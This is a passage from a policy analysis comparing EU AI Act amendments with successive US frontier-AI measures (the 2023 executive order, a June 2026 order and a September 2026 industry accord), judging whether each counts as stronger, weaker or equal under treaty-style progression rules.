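Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has denied that the amendments were a retreat. Critics say they weakened the policy, and others complain that they were too timid. Virkkunen's claim is fairly accurate for frontier models, where the main duties are unchanged, but not for high-risk systems, where the rules start later and have a larger exemption. The complaint about timidity concerns whether the policy is better, which is a separate question from whether it is stronger.

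Only the second column of the verdicts would probably count under a treaty on frontier AI. The EU would have avoided a clear regression, but a verdict of "equal" doesn't satisfy a progression rule. To pass, the EU would have to persuade a panel that the AI Office's new powers make its policy on frontier models stronger.

### Whether the EU can justify its losses

In the recitals, the European Union gives three reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, member states were slow to set up their authorities, and compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

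Late standards would probably count as a reason of general interest under the Belgian test. The French test is harder to meet because the EU would have to show that the untested systems are harmless or that some new rule gives equivalent protection. The recitals' stated aim of not lowering protection is not evidence of either. A body applying the UN covenant's approach would ask about alternatives. The Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications" in place of missing standards, so the body would ask why those couldn't have filled the gap.

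A good reason for the delay would not justify the later cut-off, which exempts more systems. If providers needed more time because the standards were late, the EU could have delayed the requirements and still applied them afterwards to systems released in the meantime. The Article 2(13) test would not excuse the later cut-off either, because it covers only requirements that product law replaces. A fair entry for testing would be "regression: delay excused, wider exemption not excused", though a panel that followed the French rule strictly would excuse neither.

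### The United States: the 2023 order and its revocation

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, the order's record in the AGORA policy database, lists it as applying mainly to government and as now defunct. One part did bind companies, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President compel firms to supply information.

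That part required a company to report to the government if it was developing, or planned to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The company had to describe its training plans, security measures and protection of the model's weights, and hand over the results of red-team (adversarial) tests.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and put no reporting duty in its place. This is the easiest verdict in either case because scope, trigger, testing duties and enforcement all fell. The old policy therefore dominates the new one, and the change also fails any floor and gets a negative score under every set of positive weights.

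Coders could still disagree about how much the country lost, but they could not count the revocation as progress. The order required companies to report test results but arguably did not require them to run any tests, so a strict coder would put it at level 0 for who tests and a generous one at level 1. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for quarterly reports in 2024 but had not finished it. Few models were large enough to be covered, since only two public ones exceeded 10^26 operations even in April 2025. But the order also applied to models still in training, and the number of covered models would have grown each year without any amendment.

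### The June 2026 order

The accord of September 2026 followed an earlier policy, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

The order nonetheless set up a review of new models. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), it gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The same agencies decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model 30 days before its planned release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling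 for government access to frontier AI models*. The law firm Alston & Bird notes in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence or permit.

PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls the logic of the two presidents' orders "structurally identical", because both aim to let the government see powerful models before the public does. White House officials call Biden's approach top-down and describe their own as cooperation with industry. Both descriptions are fair, since the orders have a similar purpose but only Trump's lets a company lawfully refuse.

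An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days of access. PPC Land reports that industry objected and that the final text cut the period to 30 days. The draft never took effect, so, like a vetoed bill, it isn't part of the baseline.

When a trigger is classified, nobody outside the government knows the benchmark or the pass mark, so nobody outside can list the covered models or notice if the agencies raise the pass mark. A treaty panel would need confidential access or would have to leave the trigger unranked.

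### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models in training and in use, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and stop them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways
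- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives the reports

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open whether these steps should become law "over time". It doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

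Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and it might treat a broken public promise of an audit as deception. But that power predates the accord and existed under every policy compared here.

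The accord at first set no deadlines for developers to change their practices and named no official to check whether they had. The companies agreed on dates when they met the administration on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have a board committee meet by 31 January as well. The published milestones still don't name an official who must check. Crowell & Moring add that many developers already have internal safety teams, so the auditor is likely to be the largest practical change.

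### The accord against its predecessors

| | 2023 order | June 2026 order | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force on developers | Binding | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Scope | Any company developing such a model, released or not | Developers that choose to take part | Six signatories |
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | A classified cyber benchmark | A company's signature; "frontier" has no number |
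| Testing | Developer reports red-team results to the government | Government gets access 30 days before release | Developer monitors its models; an outsider checks the controls |
| After a bad result | The government learns of it | No power to block release | The company is to fix the problem |
| Enforcement | Power to compel information | None | None |

The June order covers cyber capabilities and government access before release. The accord is stronger because it also covers biological and chemical dangers and adds monitoring during training, an outside auditor and a board committee. It does not end the arrangement for government access, so the United States kept every voluntary measure it had in June and gained several more.

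Crowell & Moring suggest a less favourable reading, in which the accord moves "in the other direction" from June, away from government scrutiny and towards self-policing. If the access arrangement fell out of use, the accord would in effect have replaced it. The two would not be comparable, because the access arrangement lets the government examine the model itself, while the accord lets an auditor examine a company's controls. As with the Illinois audit, that needn't include testing the model. A reviewer should therefore ask how many developers have given the government access since September.

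The accord contains more testing commitments than the 2023 order but far less to make companies keep them. Its scope is narrower in that a company that didn't sign has no commitments, however large its models. It may also be wider, because a signatory's commitments could cover a frontier model trained with less than 10^26 operations. The government gets less information under the accord because the auditor reports to the company's board, whereas under the 2023 order the results went to the government.

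### The US verdicts

Because voluntary codes go on a separate list, the result for late 2026 needs two columns.

| Baseline | Binding duties only | If promises counted as much as duties |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Equal | Stronger |
| No frontier policy, as in early 2025 | Equal | Stronger |
| 2023 order | Weaker | Not comparable |

The first column doesn't depend on the combining rule. The United States had no binding federal duty to test or report frontier models before or after the accord. Compared with 2023, it has lost duties on every dimension and gained none. A government that presented the accord as its new commitment would fail a progression rule, which requires a result better than "equal".

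The second column is much less stable. Suppose a generous coder scores the accord two levels above the 2023 order on testing, one level below it on enforcement, and equal to it on scope and trigger. With weights from 0.1 to 0.3, the total ranges from −0.1 to +0.5, so the accord usually comes out ahead. If a stricter coder scores the accord one level higher on testing and one level lower on each of the others, the total is between −0.8 and −0.4. A floor rule requiring at least one power to compel a developer to act would reject the accord under any coding.

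A reviewer who counts voluntary promises must count earlier ones too. Crowell & Moring note that Biden obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, in July and September 2023. Those commitments included testing by outsiders before release. The accord adds a board committee and a check on internal controls, but it has fewer signatories and doesn't promise an outside test of each model before release. So even among voluntary measures, it isn't clearly the strongest the country has had.

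Congress had adopted nothing binding by 2 December 2026, when Keith described states acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". The first column could still change. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who heads the administration's Super Intelligence Force, wants a process for reporting incidents, and that the Force is considering making it compulsory. The Force's recommendations are due on 1 February 2027, 120 days after 4 October. A binding duty to report incidents would be progress compared with the accord, but it would not be comparable with the 2023 order unless it also restored the reports on training and test results.

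The other effort is the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would cover developers that train models above 10^26 operations. The 2023 order used the same general threshold. Lau and colleagues add that the version now in preparation would require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. If Congress passed it, federal policy would probably be stronger than the 2023 order on testing duties and enforcement. Its trigger might be narrower, though, because the 2023 order also set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. If the Act left that out, it could miss small biological models that the order covered.
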